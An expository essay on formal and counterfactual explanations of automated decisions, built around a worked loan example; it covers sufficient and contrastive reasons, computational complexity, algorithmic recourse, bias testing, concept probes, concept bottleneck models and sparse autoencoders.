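A contrastive reason is a set of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed while everything else stayed the same. Ben's minimal contrastive reasons are {income} and {debt, missed payments}. All of his sufficient reasons contain at least one feature from each of these sets, and no smaller set of features does.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this holds for every model and every case, building on work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults. Suppose someone fixes a set S of features, and some contrastive reason lies entirely outside it. Changing the features in that contrastive reason could then flip the decision without touching S, so S was not sufficient. A sufficient reason must therefore include a feature from every contrastive reason. Any set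 that does so is sufficient, because every way of flipping the decision changes something in it. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that include a feature from every contrastive reason, and the same is true with the two kinds of reason swapped. For Ana, the contrastive reasons are {income}, {debt} and {missed payments}, so the only set that includes a feature from each is the whole application.

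The questions "what was enough?" and "what would have changed it?" can therefore be answered from the same information. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive reason. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that finding the contrastive reasons first, then working out which sets include at least one feature from each, is often faster than looking for a smallest sufficient reason directly.

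### The cost of a guarantee

The search could be difficult because there are so many sets to choose from, with 30 features giving more than a billion. Checking a single set could also be difficult, because the guarantee covers every value the free features could take.

Neither is a problem for a linear model. Ben needs another 25 points. Changing his income could gain him up to 70, his debt 15 and his missed payments 10. Features can be left free to vary only if their possible gains add up to less than 25, so the smallest reason comes from fixing the features with the largest gains first, until the rest total less than 25. Fixing income leaves a possible gain of 25, which is enough to change the decision. Fixing debt as well leaves 10, so the smallest reason is his income and debt together.

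A decision tree is a series of questions about the features, where each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Checking whether a set of features settles the decision is easy, because one can follow every branch that the fixed features allow and see whether they all end in the same decision. This lets the algorithm above find a minimal reason quickly. Finding the smallest reason is much harder, because freeing one feature can prevent the algorithm from freeing several others later. In the worst case, every known method needs something like a search through the combinations of features.

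With a neural network, checking whether a set of features was enough to settle the decision can require a long search for an input that shares those features but flips the decision. Finding the smallest such set is also a hard search, and each set it considers may need its own long check.

Barceló and colleagues made these differences precise for models with yes/no features. In the table, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

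| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one set | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimal reason | fast | fast | repeated coNP-complete checks |
| Find a smallest reason | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a proposed counterexample is quick to check. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is thought to be harder still, and would probably remain hard even with a machine that solved every NP problem instantly.

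Finding a reason close to the smallest is also hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that, for neural networks, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to guarantee a reason within a factor of almost √n of the smallest, where n is the number of features. For an input with 10,000 features, √n is 100.

These are all worst-case results, and many real cases are easier. A neural-network verifier is software that can prove that no input in a given range changes a network's decision, and researchers use it as the checker in the algorithm. Verifiers have improved quickly, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) reports that they still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. The paper's method works on networks built as a sum of smaller parts, each of which reads only a few features. For now,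 a lender can realistically get a guaranteed reason for a decision made by a modest model, but not for one made by a large language model.

### Reasons that usually hold

Requiring a guarantee can also make an explanation needlessly long. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features, one with a weight of 1,000 and the rest with a weight of 1 each. The model outputs "yes" when the weights of the "yes" features add up to at least 1,250. If every feature is "yes", any sufficient reason needs 251 features, the heavy one and 250 others. Yet if only the heavy feature is fixed and the others are set by coin flips, the output is still "yes" with a probability of at least 0.999999.

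A weaker kind of reason only has to preserve the decision with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An applicant would learn that 95% of people with the same few features would also be refused. These reasons are shorter but harder to find, because fixing another feature can lower the probability of the same decision. Suppose every value in the lender's ranges is equally likely. With only Ana's income fixed at 50, the lender refuses 75% of the time. Fixing her one missed payment as well lowers this to 67%, because it excludes applicants with two or three missed payments, whom the lender would have refused.

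When a set of features only has to meet a threshold, freeing one feature at a time can stop too early. Arenas and colleagues give a decision tree with three features in which fixing all three meets a threshold of 5/8 and fixing only two never does, but fixing none also meets it. The algorithm would return all three features when none was needed. Arenas and colleagues also proved that no fast general method can find even a minimal reason of this kind for decision trees unless P = NP, which would mean that every NP problem has a fast solution.

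Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem for linear models whose yes/no features are independent and equally likely to take either value. Their method picks a random threshold very close to the requested one, estimates probabilities by sampling, and adds features in order of how strongly they support the decision. With high probability, it returns the smallest set of features that meets the threshold it picked. The difference between 95% and 94.9997% doesn't matter to an applicant, and a lender worried about overstating the figure can request a slightly higher threshold. The assumption about the features is a more serious limitation. Real incomes and debts are neither evenly spread nor independent, so a percentage calculated under that assumption could mislead applicants.

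Finding the smallest reason is harder for more complex models. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can approximate the smallest probabilistic reason for one decision of a neural network to within any bounded factor, even when the probabilities come from a dataset with a single entry. They also proved that a fast method can find a minimal set of features that settles a model's decisions on average across a dataset, even for neural networks, but a refused applicant usually wants to know about her own case. The average is easier because fixing another feature can never lower it, although it can lower the figure for one person, as it did for Ana.

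### Networks that give their own sufficient reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the network to supply the reason itself. Their network produces a prediction and also a score between 0 and 1 for every input feature. The features that score at least 0.5 are the proposed reason. During training, a second pass keeps those features, replaces or alters the rest, and checks whether the prediction survives. Training minimises

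prediction error + λ × loss of the original prediction + ξ × size of the reason

where λ and ξ set the balance between accuracy, faithfulness and brevity.

| Task | Average size of reason (share of input) | Reasons that held up in testing | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |
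| Film reviews (IMDB) | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89% |

On ImageNet, producing a reason took about a ten-thousandth of a second, while three methods for explaining ordinary networks took between two and four and a half minutes on average. That speed would suit a lender with thousands of refusals to explain, but there is no guarantee that the features given as the reason are enough to settle the decision. For nearly one in five of the ImageNet reasons, an automated search found small changes to the other pixels that flipped the prediction, and it could have missed such changes for the rest.

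The other pixels in the photographs changed only slightly, so most of each picture was still visible, and the network might not have recognised it from 0.46% of the pixels alone. For the film reviews, where a mask symbol replaced all the other words, the reasons were much longer. On the handwritten digits, a version trained with random replacements gave reasons of 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and 99.11% of them were enough to settle the decision. A person could not read a digit from five pixels, so a reason that is faithful to the network can still be meaningless to people.

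### A limit on complete explanations

In May 2026 a theorem appeared to set a more general limit. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. They count an explanation as completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes. They do not define interpretability, but assume that an explanation must at least be short. The central inequality is

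−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the right answer y for input x, |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, L is the maximum code length per character and c is a constant. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, which measures how complex the answer is.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that produces the right answer. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can compute the model's probabilities and then use a standard code to specify the right answer in about −log Q(y|x) symbols. A good model gives the right answer a high probability, so this code is short. The explanation and the code together produce the answer, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. If the answer is complex and the code is short, the explanation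 has to be long.

The theorem therefore rules out a short, exact account of everything a capable system does when its outputs are long and hard to compress. A model's published parameters are an exact account, but a long one. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a small language model with seven billion parameters contains 56 billion bits, and that a person reading non-stop would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the model would take 14 years.

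The theorem is much weaker for a single decision. A program can always just contain the answer, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the answer's length. The inequality might require a page of explanation for a page of text, but almost nothing for "refuse". It also applies only to complete faithfulness, and Suzuki and Wang leave partial explanations to future work. They conclude that rules for AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. This is compatible with the 2017 claim, because Doshi-Velez and colleagues never asked for a complete account. "Your income and debt were enough" is an exact answer to Ben's question, even though it would not let him work out the lender's formula or even his own score. For a large neural network, the obstacle to guaranteeing such an answer is the amount of computation needed to check it.

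## What would have changed the decision

Software is better suited to showing what would have changed a decision than to answering any other question about it. One example is enough to show that a change would have reversed Ana's refusal, and testing her missed payment took one extra run of the model. To guarantee that Ben's income and debt settled his refusal, software has to show that the model would refuse every application with the same income and debt.

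If Ana asked a loan officer the same question, he could only imagine the changed case, and he already knows how he decided the real one. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty with hiring managers. A manager who doesn't fully understand his own choice can't reliably say what he would have done with an applicant of another race, let alone one with slightly more work experience.

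### Probing and searching

Someone who already suspects a particular feature can change it and rerun the model, which is called direct probing. If they don't have a feature in mind, they need a counterfactual search, which looks for the input closest to the original that gets the other outcome. The result is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan".

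Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the standard formula for the search:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Ana's application, x′ is the altered version, f(x′) is its score, y′ is the score she needs and d measures distance. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises changes to the original application. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ to put more weight on the target, and repeats until the score is close enough to y′.

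Suppose the program may change only Ana's income and measures distance in thousands. The best income is still 50 with λ = 0.1, but it is 54.5 with λ = 1 and 54.95 with λ = 10. As λ grows, the answer approaches 55 without reaching it, so a program that must produce an approval has to aim slightly past the threshold.

To find what would have changed a decision, the search holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input data. Ordinary training does the reverse, so the same optimisation software can do both, even for large neural networks.

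### What "nearest" assumes

Ana could have got the loan by changing only one feature, with an income of 55, a debt of 20 or no missed payments. Combinations would also work, such as an income of 52 with a debt of 24. All of these answers are true, and which one she hears depends on the distance measure. In the table, the distance is the sum of the changes after each is divided by a chosen scale.

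| Scale for income, debt and missed payments | Income up 5 | Debt down 10 | One fewer missed payment | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (units as in the formula) | 5 | 10 | 1 | missed payment |
| 100, 60, 3 (full range of each feature) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 | income |
| 5, 20, 1 (applicants with similar incomes and very different debts) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | debt |

Each answer ranks first on one of these scales. The first scale is arbitrary because it counts a missed payment as equal to a thousand in income. The other two are both reasonable, but they rank different answers first.

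Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. A large change in a feature that varies widely then counts as small. Adding up the changes without squaring them also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features. If the lender squared the changes to Ana's income and debt and left her payment record alone, the nearest answer on the first scale would be an income of 54 and a debt of 28, which is harder to act on than a change to only one of them. However, if more than half of all applicants have no missed payments, that feature's median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula can't divide by it.

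Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted below-average grades for one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distances, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction raised the grade average to 8.4, far higher than any real student could have. With rescaled features, the smallest change gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With the distance they recommended, it raised only the exam score, to 34.9.

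The search also suggested impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −1, when it treated race, recorded as 0 or 1, as a number that could take any value. A similar search might return the result that Ana would get the loan with half a missed payment, which is correct under the formula but has no real meaning. Wachter and colleagues fixed the problem by trying each permitted value of race separately and keeping the nearer result.

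Restricting the values is much harder for photographs. The smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image often alters many pixels so slightly that a person can barely see the difference. Engineers call these altered images adversarial perturbations and study them as a security problem, but mathematically they are counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues concluded that whether the altered input is possible matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

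The idea of nearness comes from David Lewis's 1973 philosophical theory, in which "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, translate this into computing by treating each possible input as a world and the distance between inputs as the measure of likeness. The translation is exact for simple yes/no features, but it doesn't settle which distance to use, and philosophers have never agreed on one. Wachter and colleagues therefore often prefer to give people several varied counterfactuals instead of the single nearest one. Ana would be better served by all three of her answers than by only the one that the lender's scale ranked first.

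### Comparing two applicants

Cleo has an income of 56, owes 40 and has missed no payments. She scores 36 and gets her loan, although she owes more than Ana. Copying one feature at a time between their applications shows which differences were decisive.

| Feature copied | Ana's score with Cleo's value | Cleo's score with Ana's value |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 31, approve | 30, approve |
| Debt | 20, refuse | 41, approve |
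| Missed payments | 35, approve | 26, refuse |

Ana would have got the loan with either Cleo's income or Cleo's clean payment record. Cleo would have been refused with Ana's payment record, but not with Ana's income. The question "Why didn't Ana get the loan when Cleo did?" therefore has two sufficient answers, while "Why did Cleo get the loan when Ana didn't?" has one. A lender that answers only one of these questions gives a true but incomplete explanation.

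If two applicants differ in 20 features, there are more than a million combinations to copy from one to the other, so a full comparison soon requires a lot of computation. Checking whether the model treats similar people consistently requires less. In the version of the lender's formula with the extra 8-point penalty, removing a missed payment gains 18 points for someone who owes 30 but only 10 for someone who owes 20. Two probes reveal this difference, though they can't show whether the lender has a good reason for it.

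### Impossible changes

Ana can't go back and make the payment she missed, but the counterfactual still describes the model correctly. If the lender's records are wrong and she did pay on time, she can use it to find the entry to dispute. Wachter and colleagues gave this kind of check as one reason for leaving cause and effect out of their method, because one entry can be wrong while the others are right.

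However, the counterfactual is useless as advice. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) give a similar example in *ElliCE*, using a German credit dataset. Their program first proposed changing an applicant's age. When they set it to keep age fixed and make fewer changes, it proposed a smaller loan over a shorter period. Researchers use the term algorithmic recourse for finding changes that a person could actually make. It usually starts with someone listing which features can change, in which direction and by how much.

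A human adviser rarely needs such a list. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues noted that AI systems were poor at common-sense reasoning, but language models have since made crude mistakes much easier to catch. A current model can flag a suggestion that someone get younger or have half a missed payment, even if no programmer anticipated the error. General knowledge can indicate that a raise is more realistic than a windfall, but not whether Ana's employer would give her one.

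### Changes that bring other changes

Counterfactual search usually treats features as independent, as if Ana could alter one and leave everything else as it was. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how this can lead to bad advice. Their imaginary lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000 when savings are counted five times, but she needs $225,000. According to the usual search, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to her savings, which would be just enough (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). She would then need a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000.

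Ignoring side effects can also produce advice that fails. In another of their examples, farmers move a rice paddy to higher ground because a model predicts a better yield there. But the temperature drops by roughly 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the predicted yield may not improve.

Causal recourse looks for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input:

minimise cost(A), subject to f(x after A) = approve

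where "x after A" includes everything that follows from the action. In the savings example, the calculation has three steps. The applicant's savings are $2,500 more than 30% of her salary, so the program first attributes that amount to her personal circumstances. It then sets her salary to $85,000. Finally, it works out her new savings as 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which makes $28,000.

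Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on an ordinary counterfactual is generally sure to work only if the features a person changes don't affect any others. Otherwise, the applicant would have to hold the other features in place, perhaps with extra effort. Their method needs the exact equations that link the features, in a form that lets the program work backwards to each person's circumstances. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences two features at once. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that researchers who make this assumption can learn the equations from data, but that the assumption can be unrealistic. Wachter and colleagues thought building an accurate causal model and explaining it to the public would be extremely difficult, even for links as limited as those between age, weight and number of pregnancies.

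A language model could probably draft a reasonable diagram of which features affect which, because people often write about such relationships. It would probably be less reliable at estimating the size of an effect. It is common knowledge that people with higher salaries tend to save more, but not that this applicant will save 30% of her next raise. If the model guessed the percentage wrong, the resulting advice would sound just as sensible as correct advice.

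### Advice that expires

Suppose Ana's lender refits its model while she is following its advice, and the deduction for debt rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for each thousand owed. If she has raised her income to 55, she now scores 27, and if she has instead reduced her debt to 20, she scores 28. The lender refuses her again in both cases. Only the change to her payment record would still have led to approval, with a score of 32, because it cleared the old threshold by 5 points and the other two changes only just reached it.

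Most searches look for the smallest sufficient change, so their recommendations tend to only just cross the model's threshold. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) proved that recommendations requiring less effort are, on average, more likely to fail after the model is updated. Their proof assumes that updates move the threshold at random, with no overall tendency in either direction, and that recommendations requiring more effort generally land further beyond it. They also tested recommendations after retraining models on newer data, corrected data or data from another place. All three kinds of update could invalidate recommendations, including those from causal methods.

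The model can change even if the data doesn't. Many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well, and researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. Turbal and colleagues look for recommendations that would work for all of them. For a linear model, they approximate the lowest score that any model in the set would give an application x as

θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

The first part is the current model's score, where θ̂ denotes the model's parameters. The second is a safety margin that grows with ε, which sets how much worse than the current model another model may be and still belong to the set. The matrix H describes how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the parameters change, so the margin is larger where the data does little to determine the parameters. A recommendation is safe if the score minus the margin still reaches the threshold.

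Advice that still works after the model changes is harder to follow. Ana would need an income of 58, rather than the 55 in her original answer, to get the loan under both the old and new deductions for debt. Turbal and colleagues tested their method on small neural networks trained on several datasets. Each recommendation copied the features of a real past case, and they counted it as robust only if it worked for every alternative model in a test group.

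On the FICO credit dataset, all of the researchers' recommendations still worked after they retrained the network from different random starting points, and on networks whose parameters they had deliberately altered. The average distance from the original application was 3.53 in the first test and 5.06 in the second. Recommendations from an earlier method, T:Rex, were closer, at 3.12 and 2.77, but only 83% of them still worked in the first test and none did in the second. The newer method's advantage was much smaller on the German credit dataset, where 99% of T:Rex's recommendations still worked in both tests.

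A safety margin helps keep advice valid after ordinary model updates, but people following the advice can also cause an update that makes it invalid. Suppose Ana borrows 10 from her brother to pay down the debt the lender can see. Her recorded debt falls to 20 and the old formula approves her, although she owes as much as before. If many applicants did this, recorded debt would predict repayment less well, and the lender's next model would give it less weight.

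*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem through a company that selects software engineers for interview. Its model favours applicants with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. People learn something by earning a degree, but GitHub activity is mostly a sign of skill they already have. People can fake that activity with tools that post automatic updates, and once enough of them do, it no longer indicates skill.

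König and colleagues compared ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse, which both aim to change the model's prediction, with a method that aims to make the applicant better qualified. One test used a simple causal model fitted to real data on college students' grades. After the researchers refitted the prediction model to include people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80% for the two methods that targeted the prediction but didn't change for the one that targeted qualifications. The test put the first two methods at a disadvantage, because the researchers had made a symptom of ability easier to change than a cause of it. But the same incentive is common in real life, where, for example, faking GitHub activity is easier than earning a degree.

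Even advice to earn a degree can fail once the model is refitted. In one constructed example, the company rejects only applicants whose lack of GitHub activity shows that they work poorly on their own. When they reapply with degrees, they are on average less qualified than the graduates the model learned from. If they make up a fifth of the new data, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. König and colleagues proved that this can't happen under certain conditions, for example if the hidden influences on an applicant are drawn afresh each time they apply. In their experiments, advice that improved people's qualifications remained valid even where the proof didn't apply. They recommend giving only such advice, but identifying it requires knowing which features cause applicants to be qualified and which are only symptoms.

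A lender could avoid all of these problems by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if its next model produces a different result. Ana would then have the lender's commitment as well as a prediction about its software.

### Testing for unequal treatment

An investigator can test people for bias by sending matched applications to many decision-makers. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. The résumés differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interview.

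This is strong evidence of discrimination among employers in general, but it doesn't show that any particular applicant suffered from it. This difference has sometimes mattered in American courts. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that statistics about race and sentencing weren't enough to overturn a Black defendant's death sentence, because he had to prove discrimination in his own case. A single employer may also have too few records for statistical analysis. If a firm has hired 10 people in five years and considers 20 qualifications, an investigator will find almost no comparable pairs of applicants. The investigator could ask the manager for his reasons, but he may lie or not know them.

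With a model, an investigator can test one person's application directly and then repeat the test on everyone else's. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that the designers of the model's training program had to choose which outcome to predict and which data to use. An investigator can examine those choices too, for example by asking whether past sales revenue was a fair measure of a good salesperson. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that discrimination should be easier to prove when algorithms make the decisions, provided the law requires companies to keep the necessary records. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) adds that testimony and bias tests can shed light on human decision-makers but are almost certainly more expensive than examining a model, although an opaque model takes more work to examine than a transparent one.

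One good reason to be less optimistic is that a true counterfactual can leave out a more troubling one. Asher and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan if her income had been €100,000 instead of €50,000. That may be true, but it may also be true that a man with her income would have got the loan. They argue that a fair explanation must include the second fact as well.

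The law-school experiment shows how easily a search can miss such a fact. With the recommended distance measure, the counterfactuals for both Black students included becoming white, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. A white student who saw only her own counterfactual might have thought that the network ignored race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that changes race shows that race mattered, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Anyone who wants to know whether race mattered has to test for it directly.

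Direct probing can also miss unequal treatment. If a lender never gives its model the applicant's race, there is no race input to change, so the model passes the test automatically. It may still treat people differently by race, because other features can act as proxies. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warned that AI systems can easily reconstruct sensitive facts from data such as shopping habits. In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, which checks whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another race, allowing for whatever else in the application would then have been different. This test requires a causal model, with all the assumptions that causal recourse needs.

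A failed probe also doesn't always mean that someone was wronged. Suppose some teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than for white students of equal ability. A college's model that knows each applicant's race can learn to correct for this, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that in some cases giving the model this information is the best way to counter the bias. A probe would show that race affects the model's predictions, but not that it makes them fairer. This doesn't settle whether the correction is legal.

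Testing a model also requires being able to run it. Ana can't resubmit her application a thousand times, and a regulator can do so only if the lender has kept the version of the model that refused her. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that, without rules on records and access, detecting discrimination could become even harder. Systems that retrain constantly, such as those that place online advertisements, may replace a model before anyone saves a copy.

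## What must be prepared before anyone asks: terms and records

So far, every explanation of why Ana was refused has used her income, debt and missed payments, which are both inputs to the model and terms she understands. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that reads two years of her bank transactions. The network's inputs are thousands of dates and amounts, and none is called "missed payment". Telling Ana that the 1,408th transaction counted against her might be accurate, but it would mean nothing to her.

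In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues gave a medical example of the mismatch between a system's inputs and the terms people use. Hospital software may take in tens of thousands of variables about a patient's diagnoses, drugs and procedures, while a doctor uses the word "sepsis" for a whole pattern of them. The group wanted designers to prepare such human terms in advance, so designers must also supply examples from which a system can learn them. The stored records must be complete enough for someone to reconstruct each decision.

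### Detecting a concept

Researchers call a human term such as "sepsis" or "age" a concept. The direct way to make a concept available for explanations is to train a classifier to recognise it, using cases that people have labelled. A classifier trained on the original inputs can describe a case in human terms, but it doesn't show how the model processed that case. Researchers therefore often train the classifier on the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes at an intermediate step. A linear classifier trained on activations is called a linear probe.

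A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. The probe can succeed just because the concept tends to accompany something else. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a network for diagnosing skin cancer. None of the network's training images contained a certain artificial microscope mark, so it can't have learned to rely on the mark. Yet as the correlation between the mark and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 across sets of test images, the probe's score for the mark rose too, reaching 12% of the total importance across 18 concepts.

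Their own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in the activations each concept explains after allowing for the other concepts and the outcome. By this measure, the mark explained less than 1% of the variation in the network's last two layers. ICON also reports how much variation the listed concepts leave unexplained, which gives some warning to an auditor who forgot to list an important one. In simulations, its accuracy levelled off at about 250 labelled cases. It can still miss concepts that a network encodes in a complicated, nonlinear way.

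### Testing a concept's influence

Been Kim and colleagues designed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in 2017 to measure whether moving the activations towards a concept would change the output. To find out whether "irregular income" matters to Ana's lender, an auditor would gather some accounts with irregular income and a random set of other accounts, run both through the network, and train a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction v that leads from the random accounts towards the concept is the concept activation vector. For each refused applicant x, the auditor calculates

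S(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the applicant's activations and f for the network's score in favour of refusal. S(x) is the rate at which that score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of refused applicants for whom S(x) is positive, so 0.5 means no consistent influence in either direction. It describes the refused applicants as a group. Only S(x) at Ana's own activations concerns her case, and like any gradient it covers only small changes.

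The TCAV score is the share of cases in which S(x) is positive, regardless of its size. If S(x) is +0.001 for seven applicants out of ten and −0.001 for the other three, the score is 0.7, which looks like a real effect although the concept makes almost no difference to anyone. A slightly different v could flip several of those signs, and v varies with the random accounts the auditor picks. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that using more random examples steadily reduces the variation in S(x), but the TCAV score can stay unstable if some cases have a sensitivity of zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the count of signs with a smooth function, so that a tiny change in S(x) can no longer switch a case from 0 to 1.

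A steadier score doesn't help if v points towards the wrong thing. Rane and colleagues also tested a timestamp that appeared in no training image. The standard concept vectors gave it between 0.5% and 11% of the total importance, and the share varied widely between very similar sets of test images.

### Models that must use named concepts

A developer can build a network that has to base its decisions on named concepts, instead of searching for concepts in a finished network. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in two stages. The first turns the raw input into a score for each concept, and the second, usually a weighted sum, turns those scores into a decision. Ana's lender could train the first stage to estimate income, debt and missed payments from her transactions, and keep its old formula as the second. If the first stage wrongly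 counted a missed payment, Ana could correct the count and see the new decision.

Labelling is a large part of the preparation. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built two models with only six concepts each. The model for detecting fraudulent emails required 6,384 concept labels, and the model for distinguishing two species of sparrow required 28,470. They then tested whether the concepts helped people, using a total of 705 participants. On emails that the model had misclassified, people who saw its concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its prediction. Across all emails, the figures were 83% and 81%, and the difference was not significant. They concluded that people benefit when the task seems difficult to them, the concepts are easy to recognise, and they actively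 try changing the concepts.

All of this assumes that each score measures the concept it is named after. But a concept score is often a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, and a model can learn to use the values in between to pass on other information that improves the decision. Researchers call this leakage. One test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that "has wheels" applies to images at random, and retrain the model. If its decisions depend on the labelled concepts, its accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this happened to a design that passes on only yes-or-no values. A "label-free" design, which normally takes its labels from an image-and-text model rather than from people, stayed almost as accurate as before, so its concept names had very little to do with how it classified the images.

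*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) reports a small example from a model that detects pain in sheep from their faces. The model labelled six noses "extended V" that human annotators had labelled "shallow U". All six belonged to sheep that the model classed as pain-free, and the wrong label counted towards that result each time. The model had learned a visual cue that goes with pain-free sheep, but it was not the nose shape named in the explanation.

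Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for leakage in the field's standard test, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels such as "curved beak". They trained classifiers using only the labels people had given each photograph, and the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time. The reported accuracy of widely used concept models is above 70%. The labels are noisy and a model could pick up real evidence that they miss, so a model could exceed 37.5% without leakage. But when they restricted each concept score to a small patch of the picture, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, which suggests much of the extra accuracy came from other parts of the picture. Even with this restriction, the scores for wing and tail concepts often relied on the bird's head. In another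 popular design, hiding the relevant body part barely changed the concept's score.

The usual training labels make this more likely. Developers give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, even if the bird's legs are out of the frame. These labels match the ones for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network can score perfectly on them by recognising the species first and then looking up its typical concepts, which reverses the reasoning in the explanation. If someone corrects "curved beak", the second stage uses the correction as evidence about the whole species, so the new decision doesn't show what the beak contributed.

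### Features found without labels

The methods above all require someone to list the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Xie and Al-Moubayed applied to GPT-2, can produce candidates without a list. It relies on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has activation numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of them at a time. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations h from its long list of values z, most of which are zero:

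ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each dᵢ is a learned direction and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, and the second pushes most values to zero. A person or a language model then reads the passages that make a given zᵢ large and names the feature based on them.

This formula does not directly reward finding the concepts the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. This is a serious weakness for explaining individual decisions, because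 a single refusal may depend on something rare.

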